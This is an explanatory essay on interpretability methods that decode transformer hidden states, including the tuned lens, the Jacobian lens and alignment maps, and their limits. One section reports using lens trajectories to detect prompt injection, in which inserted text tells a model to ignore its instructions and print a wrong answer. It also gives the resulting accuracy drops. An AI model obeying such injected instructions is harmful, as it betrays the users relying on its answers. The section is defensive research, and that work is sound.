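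One affine map can stand in for dozens of layers partly because most layers change a state only a little. When Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers from Pythia 6.9B, removing the first did serious damage, but removing any other barely raised the perplexity. They also compared each layer's update with the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At every layer, the update pointed slightly against that direction at least 95% of the time. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size, but those between random vectors of the same dimension would almost never reach 0.001. Each layer thus tends to improve the prediction a little, as the lens assumes in treating the model as doing "iterative inference". *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) extended the method to two recurrent architectures because they also build up their states by adding updates.

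The tuned lens is also much less biased than the logit lens, but its training objective nearly guarantees this. Without the normalization, the loss is at a minimum with respect to $b_\ell$ only if

$$W_U^\top(\bar q_\ell - \bar p) = 0,$$

where $\bar q_\ell$ and $\bar p$ are the average probabilities that the lens and the final layer give to each token. The two averages can then differ only in ways that no change to the offset could correct. Low bias therefore isn't independent evidence that the lens decodes a particular state correctly.

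A better test of the drift explanation is to use a translator on a layer it wasn't trained on. Belrose and colleagues define the transfer penalty from $\ell$ to $\ell'$ as the rise in cross-entropy loss when the translator trained on layer $\ell$ decodes states from layer $\ell'$. In Pythia 12B, the penalties were small between nearby layers and grew with distance. They were also larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and penalty. The penalties weren't symmetric. Translators did worse when moved from a layer with the outlier dimensions to one without them than when moved in the opposite direction.

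Translators trained on one model can also be used on another. Belrose and colleagues combined translators from LLaMA 13B with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. On general text, the transferred lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, there was no significant difference. Fine-tuning seems to have changed little about the format of the hidden states, at least in this pair of models from 2023.

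### Aiming at the final state instead of the final distribution

At about the same time, Din, Karidi and colleagues proposed a similar method in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023). They also fitted a linear map from an earlier hidden state to the end of the network, but by regression on the later state itself:

$$\min_{A}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert A h_\ell - h_L\rVert^2.$$

This loss involves neither the vocabulary nor the unembedding. The difference shows up in the earlier toy example with a third entry that has no effect on the logits. Suppose the final state is $(2,1,5)$, which gives "cat" 73%, "dog" 27% and "sun" 0.5%, and compare two approximations of it:

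| Approximation | Squared error | Top token | KL divergence from the true output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,1,0)$ | 25 | cat | 0 |
| $(1,2,5)$ | 2 | dog | 0.66 bits |

The second approximation has a lower regression error than the first, although it returns the wrong word. The tuned lens's loss is lower for the first approximation, even though its third entry is completely wrong.

With a full matrix, the conflict is milder than the table suggests, because each output entry has its own row in $A$ and can be fitted without worsening the fit of the others. The conflict is sharper when the map is narrow. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) describes a shortcut with fewer parameters that passes the state through a bottleneck 1% as wide. The bottleneck can't preserve every entry accurately, and minimizing squared error favours those with the largest variance, whether or not they affect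 the next token.

One advantage of regression is that the target can be any later layer. For example, a map from layer 10 to layer 20 produces an approximate state that the remaining layers can continue from. A tuned lens has to match only the output distribution, so its translated state may differ from the real final state in any way that $W_U$ ignores. This is harmless when reading out latent predictions, but it makes $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ an unreliable reconstruction of $h_L$.

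### What the trajectories were used for

A tuned lens gives a latent prediction at each layer. Belrose and colleagues call the sequence of these predictions a prediction trajectory, and they tried three uses for it.

The first was to detect prompt injection, an attack in which untrusted text in the prompt tells the model to disregard its instructions. They gave Pythia 12B nine tasks, mostly multiple-choice, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every possible answer at every layer. They trained two standard outlier detectors on normal prompts only, then tested how well the detectors picked out the attacked ones. The scores below are for one detector, the local outlier factor. Each score is the probability that it ranks a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random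 normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Mahalanobis baseline | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
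| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

The tuned lens clearly beats the logit lens on most tasks, though the gap is smaller with the second detector, an isolation forest (the logit lens scores 0.89 on BoolQ with it). The baseline matched or beat the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks without turning hidden states into tokens. It measures how far the middle layer's hidden state lies from normal states, relative to their usual spread in each direction. The attack evidently changes the hidden states in a way that can be detected without a lens. But a trajectory also gives a person a record to inspect, including the layer at which the answers diverge.

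The second use was to measure how difficult an example is. A prompt's prediction depth is the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. Belrose and colleagues compared it with the training step after which the model's answer to the same prompt stopped changing, using 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B. Prompts that took longer to settle in training also tended to settle at deeper layers. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they report, from 0.16 on RTE to 0.66 on PiQA, and it was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. On QQP, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. A settled answer can still be wrong, and on LogiQA the final model was right only 21% of the time.

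Third, they revisited a result that Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt obtained with the logit lens in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). If a prompt contains worked examples with wrong labels, the model tends to copy the errors, but predictions from earlier layers are often more accurate than the final one. The logit lens couldn't be used to test this in BLOOM and GPT-Neo. With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. The translators can't have produced that peak by imitating the final answers to these prompts, since those answers were no better than guesses. The peak shows that an affine map can recover the better answer from the middle layers, but not that the model had ever settled on it.

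"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also applies the lens to the model's weights, by decoding the directions in which its components write to the residual stream. In a Pythia model with 125 million parameters, each list of top tokens was scored by how similar the tokens were in meaning. For the directions in which attention heads write, the score rose from 0.116 with the logit lens to 0.167 with the tuned lens. But the score for randomly shuffled weights rose almost as much, from 0.070 to 0.116. The tuned lens thus produced token lists from shuffled weights that were about as coherent as those the logit lens produced from real ones, so a coherent list doesn't prove that the tuned lens decoded anything. In preliminary tests on larger models, the advantage over shuffled weights shrank further.

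### From 20 billion parameters to 70 billion

The November 2025 revision of Belrose and colleagues' paper still covers no model larger than 20 billion parameters and none newer than Vicuna. One reason others were slow to go further is that training translators for large models takes a lot of memory and compute. The number of weights in a translator grows with the square of the model's width, and computing the loss requires a score for every vocabulary token at every position. Another reason is that some models had no public translators. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used ready-made translators for Llama 2 and Llama 3 but had to leave the tuned lens out for Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

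Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduced both costs. They restrict the translator's matrix to

$$A_\ell = I + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}\,BC,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $C$ has only $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With $r = 64$ and a width of 8,192, a translator shrinks from 67 million parameters to about one million. For the loss, they compute the terms for the model's most probable tokens exactly and estimate the rest from a random sample. In this way they trained 482 lenses for the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, covering the inputs and outputs of attention and MLP blocks as well as the residual stream. They also ran eight training steps on a model with 405 billion parameters, which shows that the code works at that size but doesn't yield a usable lens.

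Their comparisons on GPT-2 Small indicate how much a reading depends on the translator. A lens with $r = 384$ has as many parameters as the ordinary tuned lens and matched the model's output about equally well, with an average KL divergence of 0.539 against 0.543. Yet the two lenses agreed on the top token only 79% of the time on average across layers. With $r = 64$, agreement averaged 70% and was only 57% at the first layer. Early predictions are spread over many tokens, so a tiny difference can change which token ranks first. Still, a single top token from an early layer is weak evidence if an equally good translator returns a different one.

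The matrices aren't unique either. Cutting a trained full matrix down to its best rank-64 version raised the KL divergence at the final layer by 54%, but training a matrix at rank 64 from the start gave a KL divergence within 7% of the full matrix's. So quite different matrices can produce nearly the same predictions, because their outputs only have to match for states that occur, and only in the directions that $W_U$ uses.

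Prompt-injection detection also worked on the larger models. On the five tasks where the 2023 detector had been almost perfect, Pettyjohn and colleagues got an average score of 0.997 at every model size. Scores were still lower on the harder tasks, where their lenses got 0.80 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 on SciQ at 70 billion parameters, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for the logit lens.

They also used the lenses to decide where to intervene, with mixed results. In one experiment, they added a vector for the missing intermediate fact to help models answer questions that require two facts. At a strong setting, adding it at the layer chosen with the lens gave 82% of the largest possible gain in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 66% at the last layer. But the lens was misleading when they looked for the source of toxic output in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The outputs of MLP blocks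 showed the least toxicity through the lens, yet changing them reduced toxic text the most.

The translators don't help with every task. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from lens readings whether a model's answer to a factual question was correct. They tested three Llama models on two sets of questions, and the logit lens did slightly better than the tuned lens in all six cases (0.790 against 0.782 for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, on the same scale as the injection scores). The most informative features came from the final layer, where the two lenses coincide, but neither lens was consistently better in classifiers for individual layers. A classifier can learn to correct a constant distortion by itself, so a translator helps it less than it helps a person who reads the tokens directly.

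The tuned lens did worst on images. Many models that accept images convert each patch of a picture into a vector and feed it to a language model alongside the text. *LatentLens* (2026) measured how often readings at these positions were interpretable in four such models. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one model and did worse in the other three. In the model that combines OLMo with the image encoder CLIP, it helped at early layers, but at layers 24 to 31 the share of interpretable readings fell by 31 to 44 points. A translator that had stayed at its starting point would have avoided this drop. One possible cause is that translators are trained to match the model's final distribution, which may be meaningless at image positions because developers usually don't train such models to predict anything there. If so, a translator that matches it more closely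 will return less sensible words.

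## What an affine readout can add and what it can miss

Belrose and colleagues defend the tuned lens against the problem that control tasks expose in probes by noting that the lens learns from the model's own outputs, not from human labels. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) goes further, treating this as a guarantee that the lens can't learn anything the model hasn't already computed.

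The argument works for facts that could only come from labels. But the target only determines which answers the translator should give, so the translator may get them from parts of the hidden state that the downstream layers ignore.

### A coordinate that the model never reads

Suppose a hidden state has three entries, $a$, $b$ and $s$, each either 1 or −1. The downstream layers compute the XOR of $a$ and $b$, outputting "yes" if they differ and "no" if they are equal. All four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common. The downstream layers never read $s$, but it matches their output (1 for "yes", −1 for "no") 90% of the time for each combination of $a$ and $b$.

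An affine readout gives "yes" a lead over "no" of

$$g = w_a a + w_b b + w_s s + c$$

and returns "yes" when $g$ is positive. It can't compute XOR from $a$ and $b$ alone. The two "yes" states are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and their values of $g$ add up to $2c$. Those of the two "no" states, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, also add up to $2c$. To get all four right, $2c$ would have to be positive and negative at once. (The example leaves out the final normalization, which isn't linear and makes a real tuned lens slightly more flexible.)

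Training therefore puts weight only on $s$. Changing the signs of $a$ and $b$ together changes neither the output nor $s$, so any weight on them raises the average loss. The loss is lowest at $g = 2.2\,s$, which gives 90% probability to whichever answer $s$ indicates. On ordinary text, this lens agrees with the model 90% of the time. If we then set $s$ to its average, zero, the lens gives each answer 50% on every text, but the model's output does not change.

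Real hidden states may well contain information that a trained map can read but the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the copy behaves exactly like the original, but a trained map can still read from it. They argue that ordinary models often contain directions like this without anyone adding them.

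The XOR example also shows why the supposed guarantee fails. Suppose that $s$ is the correct answer and that the model's XOR matches it only 90% of the time. The lens is then right every time, although it was trained without correct labels. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports a similar result. Its models predict sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose exact next-token probabilities a researcher can calculate. Tuned-lens predictions from early and middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the models' final outputs were. The paper concludes that a nearly optimal prediction is available in those layers and that later layers move away from it, perhaps because of patterns learned in pretraining. That may be correct, but the translators may also have picked up information that the later layers don't use.

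### Answers that arrive early

A translator can also do work that the downstream layers will do but haven't done yet. Suppose that the state at layer 10 contains a direction $c$ that stands for the Colosseum, and that an MLP at layer 20 responds to $c$ by adding $r$, a vector that $W_U$ decodes as "Rome". At layer 10 the model hasn't looked up the city. But the translator for layer 10 can include the lookup in its matrix. If $c$ has length 1, then

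$$(I + r\,c^\top)\,c = c + r,$$

and the lens returns "Rome" ten layers before the model computes it. Training rewards this, because the final distribution favours "Rome". A single matrix can store a great many such pairs. In Pythia 12B, whose states have 5,120 entries, it could store 5,120 of them exactly if the directions for the landmarks were at right angles to one another.

This translator adds nothing that the model lacks, since the downstream layers can extract "Rome" from the state and do so on this prompt. Its only error is the depth at which "Rome" appears, but people often use a lens to find that depth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, treats the tuned lens as showing that factual information often emerges much earlier in the network than the logit lens suggests. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, citing a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues in which the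 tuned lens skipped intermediate computation more aggressively than the logit lens.

When the tuned lens returns an answer at an earlier layer than the logit lens does, the state may already have contained the answer in coordinates that $W_U$ couldn't decode, or the translator may have supplied the last step itself. The reading looks the same in both cases. An affine translator can't do the non-linear part of the later layers' computation, which limits how much it can add, but it can look up a stored association.

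### Erasing the directions that the lens relies on

As evidence beyond the training target, Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that influence the tuned lens's output also influence the model's. Earlier methods could find the one direction whose removal does the most damage, but the researchers wanted a whole list, so they devised causal basis extraction.

1. Define the influence of a direction $v$ on the lens. To erase $v$ from a state, replace the state's component along $v$ with the average of that component over the dataset. The influence is the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after the erasure:

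$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big],$$

where $f$ is the lens and $r(h,v)$ is the state without $v$.

2. Search for the direction $v_1$ with the greatest influence.
3. Search again among the directions at right angles to $v_1$, which gives $v_2$, then among those at right angles to both, and so on. The search can miss the true maximum, so a later direction sometimes turns out to be more influential than an earlier one. Sort the list at the end.
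4. Run the model on a sample of texts. For each $v_i$, erase it from the hidden states at the chosen layer, let the downstream layers continue, and measure how far the final distribution moves.

In the XOR example, the first search would return the direction of $s$. Its influence on the lens would be 0.53 bits, the KL divergence between a 90–10 and a 50–50 split, and its influence on the model would be zero. On a graph with influence on the lens along the horizontal axis and influence on the model along the vertical axis, $s$ would be in the lower right corner.

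At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues found no direction that strongly influenced the tuned lens but had little influence on the model. The rank correlation between the two influences was 0.89, so directions with more influence on the lens usually had more influence on the model. This is good evidence that the tuned lens at this layer doesn't depend heavily on any single direction that has little effect on the model's output.

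The test is weaker when a lens mixes entries that the model uses with entries that it doesn't. Suppose a lens relies on the sum $u + s$, but the model uses only $u$. Causal basis extraction finds the direction halfway between the two, and erasing it changes both. The model's output changes because $u$ has changed, so the direction passes the test even though half of what the lens relies on comes from $s$.

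Sutter and colleagues found mixtures of this sort in a trained model using distributed alignment search rather than a lens. This method trains an invertible map on hidden states so that swapping one coordinate between two runs changes the output as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. For two-digit addition, they hypothesised that the model has a variable for carrying the one. If 27 + 64 receives the "no carry" value from 18 + 11, the model should then answer 81 instead of 91. With a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a pair of dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B where such swaps worked well.

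Sutter and colleagues then looked at the geometry of those two dimensions. Along one diagonal, the prompts separated into sums with a carry and sums without one. Moving a state along the perpendicular diagonal shifted the answer by ten. The trained map had combined a direction that distinguishes the prompts with another that controls the output. When they erased both dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.1% after erasing random pairs. They note that other components might have compensated, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use these dimensions for carrying.

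This shows that a linear map can produce such mixtures in an 8-billion-parameter model, and that a successful intervention along the mixed direction won't reveal them. It doesn't show that tuned lenses contain them.

Belrose and colleagues also measured the two kinds of influence differently. The lens at a given position depends only on the state at that position. When they tested the model, they erased the direction at every position at once, so part of the effect may have reached the output through attention from other tokens. A direction can therefore be influential in both measurements for different reasons.

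### Comparing the direction of the response

Even if the lens and the model depend on the same directions, they may use them differently. Erasing a direction might make "dog" more likely in the lens's output and "sun" more likely in the model's, but KL divergence would show only that both changes were large. Belrose and colleagues' second test, stimulus-response alignment, therefore compares how an intervention changes each distribution.

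The stimulus $S$ is the change in the lens's output after an intervention on the hidden state, and the response $R$ is the change in the model's output after the same intervention. To subtract one distribution from another, they subtract the log-probabilities and renormalize the result:

$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}).$$

They then compute a cosine similarity between $S$ and $R$ from the inner product

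$$\langle p, q\rangle_w = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{p_i}{g_w(p)}\,\log\frac{q_i}{g_w(q)},$$

where $g_w$ is a weighted geometric mean over the vocabulary. The weights $w_i$ come from the model's normal prediction, so that thousands of improbable tokens don't dominate the result. The cosine is 1 when the lens and the model change in exactly the same direction and −1 when they change in opposite ones.

Suppose three words are equally weighted, and an intervention doubles the probability of "dog" relative to the other two in the lens. If it raises "dog" by only a tenth relative to the other two in the model, the similarity is still 1, because the measure ignores the size of the change. If it instead raises "sun", one of the other words, relative to the remaining two in the model, the similarity is −0.5.

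For the intervention, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer and, one token at a time, replaced the state's components along them with those from another, randomly chosen text. In Pythia 160M, stimulus and response agreed better at later layers, as expected when fewer layers remain. Agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. However, each lens had its own ten directions, so the interventions differed as well as the readouts.

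The two tests complement each other, since one measures the size of an effect and the other its direction. But their main results come from different models, both with fewer than half a billion parameters. Running causal basis extraction on a much larger model would take a lot of compute, because it has to optimize directions one after another, as many as the hidden state has entries.

Both tests also average over many tokens. If a lens relied on a direction the model ignores for only one token in a thousand, and erasing that direction changed the lens's output by one bit there, the average influence would be 0.001 bits. In Pythia 410M, even the least important directions had an influence of at least 0.002 bits on the model. A rare failure like this would not stand out, even if it affected exactly the prompts someone wanted to study.

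Neither test detects when a lens gives an answer too early. In the Colosseum example, erasing $c$ at layer 10 removes "Rome" from both the lens's reading and the model's output. The lens and the model depend on the same direction and respond in the same way, even though the lens gives the answer ten layers too early.

### Information stored by size

The minimum of 0.002 bits also suggests that the lens can miss information the model uses. When Belrose and colleagues erased some directions that had almost no effect on the tuned lens, the model's output still changed slightly. Later layers may need the information in those directions for something other than predicting the next token, or they may process it in a way that an affine map can't reproduce.

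A code that uses size instead of direction is one way for the second to happen. Suppose a state has to store two items in order, each either $A$ or $B$. Let $e_A = (1,0)$ and $e_B = (0,1)$, and let the network store

$$h = 10\,e_{\text{first}} + 1\,e_{\text{second}}.$$

There are four possible states:

| First item | Second item | State | After subtracting $10\,e_{\text{first}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
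| A | A | $(11,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| A | B | $(10,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| B | A | $(1,10)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| B | B | $(0,11)$ | $(0,1)$ |

The two entries always add up to 11, so all four states lie on one line, in the order of the table. The first item is easy to decode, since it is $A$ in the upper half of the table and $B$ in the lower half. The second item alternates between $A$ and $B$, starting with $A$. An affine readout's score for $A$ minus its score for $B$ changes at a constant rate along a line, so this difference can change sign only once. The readout can therefore decode the second item correctly for at most three of the four states.

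Decoding in two steps recovers all four. The first step finds the larger entry, which gives the first item. The second subtracts ten times that item's vector and reads what is left. Each step is simple, but no single matrix and offset can replace them, because the vector to subtract depends on the first step's result.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports such codes in trained gated recurrent networks. These networks process a sequence one token at a time and carry all information about earlier tokens in a single state. They were trained to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order, so the state has to contain the whole sequence when the input ends.

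Networks with 512 or more entries in their state stored each position in its own linear subspace. Swapping one of those subspaces between two runs swapped the corresponding token. Such swaps almost never worked in the networks with 48 and 64 entries, although these networks repeated 95% and 97% of the sequences perfectly. They represented a token by the same direction at every position and marked the position by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation, because one has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next.

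To confirm this, they replaced individual tokens by adding the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled by a factor that shrinks exponentially with position. In the 64-entry network, this produced the intended sequence 87% of the time, but only 21% of the time without the exponential shrinking.

The network peels off the tokens as it produces its answer. It outputs the first token, receives that token back as its next input, and removes it from its state, which leaves the second token as the largest. In a simplified version of the network, each token is stored at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. All the later tokens together can never outweigh the current one, because their combined scale relative to it, $0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + \dots$, stays below 0.67. They could outweigh it if the factor were above 0.5.

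Csordás and colleagues also trained several decoders on the states of the 64-entry network. A linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time, and a neural network with a hidden layer did so only 4% of the time. A probe that decoded and removed one token at a time reached 97%. Accuracy therefore depended much more on the decoding procedure than on adding a hidden layer, and the linear probe's failure is weak evidence about what the network can read from its own state.

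The format also depended on how the network would later read the state. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without feeding the output tokens back in, the networks couldn't peel and learned a different code. A linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences from that code.

These experiments don't show that language models use onion codes. The networks were tiny, the task suits a code whose contents are read out in a fixed order, and larger networks tended to use linear subspaces instead. Csordás and colleagues suggest that larger models may still be a concern because they represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream, but they didn't test transformers.

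It is often hard to say why a lens has failed. Nadaf tested whether the answers that the logit lens missed in his experiments with function vectors were present in different coordinates. He used a restricted tuned lens that can rescale each entry of a state but can't mix entries. It hardly helped. In the best case, a base version of Mistral, it raised the share of decoded tokens related to the right answer from 3.4% to 5.3%. Nadaf considers this a stronger negative result than a failure of a more flexible lens would be, but it seems weaker, because a lens that can't rotate a state can't rule out that the answer was there in rotated form.

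### When the decoding map can be anything

A more powerful decoder might avoid such misses, but it has a drawback, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate with an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Their circuit has four binary inputs. One internal variable records whether the first two inputs match. A second holds the circuit's final answer, which is computed from all four inputs at once. The answer is 1 if the first two inputs match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and 0 otherwise.

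This circuit has no separate variable for whether the last two inputs match, but a single logic gate can compute it from the first variable and the final answer. A map that includes this gate turns the circuit into one that appears to compute both matches first and then combine them. The map is one-to-one, so it neither adds nor loses information, and every intervention on one description has a counterpart on the other. The two circuits are therefore equivalent in a strict sense. Geiger and colleagues connect the problem to an old philosophical debate about when a physical system implements a computation. Mapping rules that are too lax allow too many claims about what the system represents.

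*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves how far this can go with the kind of procedure used in the work on parasite features. A map $\phi$ turns a hidden state into a new set of variables, the experimenter replaces one of them with its value from another input, and $\phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into a hidden state. The network's later layers then compute the output. If the outputs match those of an algorithm under the same replacements, researchers usually conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

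With no restriction on $\phi$ except that it must be invertible, such a match exists between essentially any network and any algorithm for the same task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can match the order of the network's layers.
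- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means the map can recover the exact input from the hidden state, and the third means it can produce a state that makes the later layers give whatever output the algorithm requires. Constructing such a map requires complete knowledge of the network and the inputs, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited examples.

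Their experiments show that learning such an alignment map can be quite easy. They trained alignment maps for Pythia models on sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. For example, a sentence about Juana and Kristi ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names occur. When the map was an invertible neural network, alignment was perfect even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

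The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer map, the alignment was nearly perfect both before and after that point. Linear maps followed the model's actual performance much more closely. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

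A second set of experiments used small networks that decide whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the alignment got much worse in the third layer, which would suggest that the relevant variables are hard to manipulate there. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. On networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached more than 80%. But one algorithm, which copies the first vector and computes the rest in one step, stayed at about 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the map they used, so an alignment that exists in theory may still not be found in practice.

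Testing whether the learned maps generalize is a partial check on whether they are evidence about the model. The maps for Pythia failed on the test set when its sentences contained different names from the training sentences, apparently because they had learned something about the particular names. Maps that work only for names they have seen are poor evidence about a model. Passing a generalization test doesn't make them good evidence, though, because these maps did generalize to new sentences with familiar names.

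The theorem doesn't apply to the tuned lens, because the lens's map is affine and reads a state without putting it back. But the result matters for any attempt to use the model's own later layers as the test of what is readable. In these experiments, the intact, frozen later layers produced every output, but this didn't prevent the false alignments, because a trained map determined the states fed into those layers.

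### How much the later layers should decide

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe that measures what a component could extract from a state should have exactly the same form as that component. The probe for the final layer is therefore linear, while the probe for an attention head compares pairs of tokens as attention does. The model's architecture then determines the choice of decoder, rather than a researcher's preference for simple or complex probes.

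Pimentel and colleagues applied this to grammar in BERT, an older transformer that processes a whole sentence at once. They estimate that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. A newly trained probe with the same form as a BERT attention head could extract up to 28.0 of those bits. But none of BERT's own attention heads, with their weights frozen, produced anything close to a syntax tree. The model may still use grammar, since several heads might each have handled part of the tree. They leave that open and treat the 28 bits only as an upper limit on what such a head could use.

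A decoder with the right form but new weights can therefore still extract more than the model does. The tuned lens has a similar problem, because it applies a matrix that the model doesn't have before the model's real unembedding. Using the downstream layers with their trained weights, and nothing in front of them, avoids this problem. This readout couldn't get anything from $s$ in the XOR example, and it wouldn't return "Rome" before the layers that look it up had run.

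This stricter limit also excludes information that matters. On the Colosseum prompt, the output "Rome" may not show that the same state could also yield "Italy". What the model itself can read is also the wrong limit for judging whether a stored hidden state could leak private information, because an outsider could train a better decoder.

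## Running part of the remaining network: retained blocks and the Jacobian lens

Running all the remaining layers on an unaltered hidden state gives the model's ordinary output, whichever layer the state came from. A readout that uses the model's later computation therefore has to simplify it. Retained-block lenses keep a few of the last layers and skip the others. The Jacobian lens replaces all the remaining layers with a single linear map, their average Jacobian. Neither method is trained to produce the right words.

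### Keeping the last layers

The variant of the logit lens that nostalgebraist tried on the GPT-Neo models in 2021 leaves the last block in place:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}^{\mathrm{ext}}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h_\ell + F_{L-1}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Retaining the last block helps if that block makes a correction that $W_U$ depends on, such as adding nearly the same vector to every state. This only partly worked on GPT-Neo-2.7B. The last block was trained to process states from one layer earlier, so it may handle a state from the middle of the network no better than $W_U$ does.

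In the XOR example from the previous section, two entries, $a$ and $b$, determine the answer. A third, $s$, matches the answer 90% of the time, but no later layer reads $s$. A retained-block lens doesn't rely on $s$, because no part of the lens could have learned to use it. The lens returns the right answer if the retained block computes XOR, but not if a skipped layer does.

Langedijk and colleagues applied a similar idea to encoder-decoder transformers in 2023. In these models, an encoder processes the input, and a separate decoder generates the output while attending to the encoder's final states. Their DecoderLens gives the decoder states from an earlier encoder layer instead and runs it as usual, so each layer yields a whole piece of text. They tried it on question answering, logical reasoning, speech recognition and translation, and found that low or intermediate encoder layers solve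 some of the subtasks. But the decoder has learned a lot about which words usually follow each other, so a fluent sentence from an early layer is weak evidence about the encoder.

In 2025, Lu and colleagues compared a retained-block lens with the logit lens on the same hidden states. The model, Huginn-3.5B, is depth-recurrent, meaning it runs a block of four layers repeatedly, then passes the result through two closing layers, called the coda, and on to the unembedding. The "coda lens" sends a state from inside the loop through the coda, while the logit lens skips it. On arithmetic problems, whether a state gave interpretable tokens depended heavily on which of the four layers it came from and which lens decoded it. A researcher who used only one lens could therefore mistake a change of format for a change of content. The coda normally receives states from the last of the four layers, so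 states from the other three are not its usual input.

### The average slope of everything that follows

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, keep no layer intact. They work at Anthropic, and most of their results come from the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measure how a small change to a hidden state would alter the states at the end of the network. For one prompt, the answer is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the final state changes when entry $j$ of the hidden state changes. A change at position $t$ can also reach later tokens through attention, so there is one such matrix for every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages them all:

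$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average covers source positions, target positions and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. Computing it takes one backward pass per entry of the final state for each text (in practice in batches), but no labels and no training target. To read a state, one multiplies it by the matrix for its layer and continues with the model's own last steps:

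$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

When $J_\ell = I$, the Jacobian lens is the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the default version measures the effect on the penultimate layer's states. It leaves out the last block, which nostalgebraist kept, because including it sometimes made the readings noisier.

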